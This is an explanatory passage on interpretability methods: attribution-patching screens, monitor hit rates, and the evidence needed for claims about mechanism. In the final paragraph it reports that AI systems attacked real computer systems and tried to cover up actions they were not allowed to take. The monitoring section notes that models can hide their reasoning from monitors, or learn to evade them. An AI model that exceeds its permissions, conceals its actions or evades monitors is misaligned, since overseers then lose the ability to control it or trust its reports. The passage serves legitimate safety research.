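Researchers disagree about how soon such tests should come. Google DeepMind recommends exploring freely for a limited time, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for a task that could confirm the insight. A commenter under the post objects that planning for near-term results steers people away from the open-ended curiosity behind many important discoveries. Even if the commenter is right, a high attribution score needs to be tested before it counts as a discovery.

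### Screening before a causal check

Screening means using a score that takes little compute to decide which components to patch. Including an unimportant component wastes one patch, but an important component that is left out may never be found, because nobody looks at it again. We therefore need to know how many of the important components a screen misses.

Suppose a model has 1,000 components, of which 20 matter for a task. A researcher ranks them all with a score that takes little compute, then patches only the top 100, which include 16 of the 20.

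| Strategy | Components patched | Important components found |
|---|---|---|
| Patch everything | 1,000 | 20 |
| Patch 100 at random | 100 | 2 on average |
| Patch the top 100 | 100 | 16 |
| Patch the top 100 and 90 others at random | 190 | 16.4 on average |

The screen avoids 90% of the patching and finds eight times as many important components as a random choice of 100 would. Patching the top 100 also shows that 84 of them are unimportant, so those mistakes do little harm. But the other 900 include four important components that the results don't show.

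The researcher could check by patching a random 90 of the remaining 900. Each missed component has a 10% chance of being in this sample, so the chance of finding at least one of the four is about 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. Finding none would be weak evidence that the screen had worked. Even if the screen had missed 27 important components, the sample would contain none of them about 6% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the four, the researcher would have to patch about 475 of the 900, more than half of the patching that the screen was meant to avoid.

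Patching components in groups can complete the check with far fewer runs. If the researcher splits the 900 into ten groups of 90 and patches one group at a time, ten runs cover every component. Any group that changes the output then needs a closer look. But this can fail if two missed components in the same group have effects that cancel out.

*AtP* (2024) develops a version of this procedure for attribution patching. It uses the gradient estimate to set aside the components with the largest effects, then patches random subsets of the rest to put a statistical limit on the size of any effects the estimate missed. When the paper compared ways to approximate activation patching, attribution patching did much better than the alternatives but could miss important components in two ways.

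One problem occurs when a head gives almost all of its attention to one token. Suppose a head splits its attention between two tokens and gives one of them a weight of 0.99. The softmax is almost flat there, so the gradient predicts that lowering that token's score by 10 would reduce its weight by only 0.1, when in fact the weight would fall almost to zero. *AtP* fixes this by recalculating the softmax and using the gradient only for the later steps. The other problem occurs when large positive and negative effects nearly cancel, which can make an important component look unimportant. Switching off random parts of the backward pass reduces this cancellation.

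Information flow routes are a poor choice for screening, even though screening tolerates false alarms. Anyone who plans to patch already has counterfactual texts, so they gain nothing from a method that works without them. Attribution patching takes the equivalent of only three or four forward passes for each pair of texts, while patching everything in the example takes 1,000. Saving two or three more passes isn't worth missing even one extra component, and information flow routes did worse than attribution patching on every task in MIB's comparison.

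A researcher can validate a screen by patching every component for one task on the same model and counting how many of the important components the screen ranks near the top. For each new task, a random sample of the discarded components is then worth checking. This is much less work than showing that every score is accurate.

### Monitoring

A monitor flags outputs that need attention, such as translations that may contain hallucinations. Its scores don't have to be faithful, as long as they identify bad outputs reliably and do better than simpler alternatives, such as the model's own log-probability.

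But the hit rate has to be measured under realistic conditions. Suppose a detector catches 90% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 5% of good translations. In a test set of 10,000 translations with 1,000 hallucinations, it flags 900 hallucinations and 450 good translations, so two thirds of its warnings are correct. If only 10 of the 10,000 are hallucinations, the same detector flags nine of them along with about 500 good translations, so fewer than 2% of its warnings are correct, and it may waste more of people's time than it saves.

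A monitor's record can also go out of date. In 2025, Google DeepMind described reading a model's written reasoning as "remarkably convenient and powerful". A year later, Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey therefore sees a more urgent need for monitors that read a model's internal activations.

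Reading a model's written reasoning is very simple, and its record was good, but with models that wrote down more of their reasoning. The record of a monitor that uses attribution scores could also become out of date. Its users need to measure its hit rate again whenever the model or the type of text changes. They also need to if developers train the model to avoid the monitor's warnings, because the model might learn to change its scores without changing its behaviour.

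### Claims about mechanism

Claims about which components produced an answer, and how, need the strongest evidence. Researchers have to predict what will happen when they change those components, and then make the change. A track record in other applications and a high hit rate aren't enough, because a method can have both without identifying the right components.

Google DeepMind gives the example of a claim that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses a request. If so, removing that direction should make the model answer requests it would normally refuse. For the "Mary and John" task, a researcher might claim that five heads supply the name "Mary". If so, patching those heads should remove most of the model's preference for "Mary", patching five other heads from the same layers shouldn't, and both results should hold for sentences the researcher didn't use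 to find the heads. If other parts of the model can take over when those heads stop working, the researcher also needs to patch those parts.

Researchers can't make such predictions from ALTI's shares, because the shares don't measure effects on a logit. At most, the shares can help them choose which connections to patch, so the evidence for the mechanism has to come from the patching.

Even a well-tested mechanism may apply only to the model in which researchers found it. Madsen and colleagues point out that two models with the same accuracy can work differently inside, so explanations of the same prediction can contradict each other. To support a claim about language models in general, researchers have to repeat the interventions on several models.

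Some of the most practical work at Anthropic requires this kind of evidence. Lindsey writes that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it took a particular action and which parts of the context influenced it. They can't learn that from a monitor's hit rate over thousands of outputs. An attribution method can identify a sentence in the prompt that may have mattered. The investigators can then rewrite that sentence, run the model many times with each version, and see whether its behavior changes.
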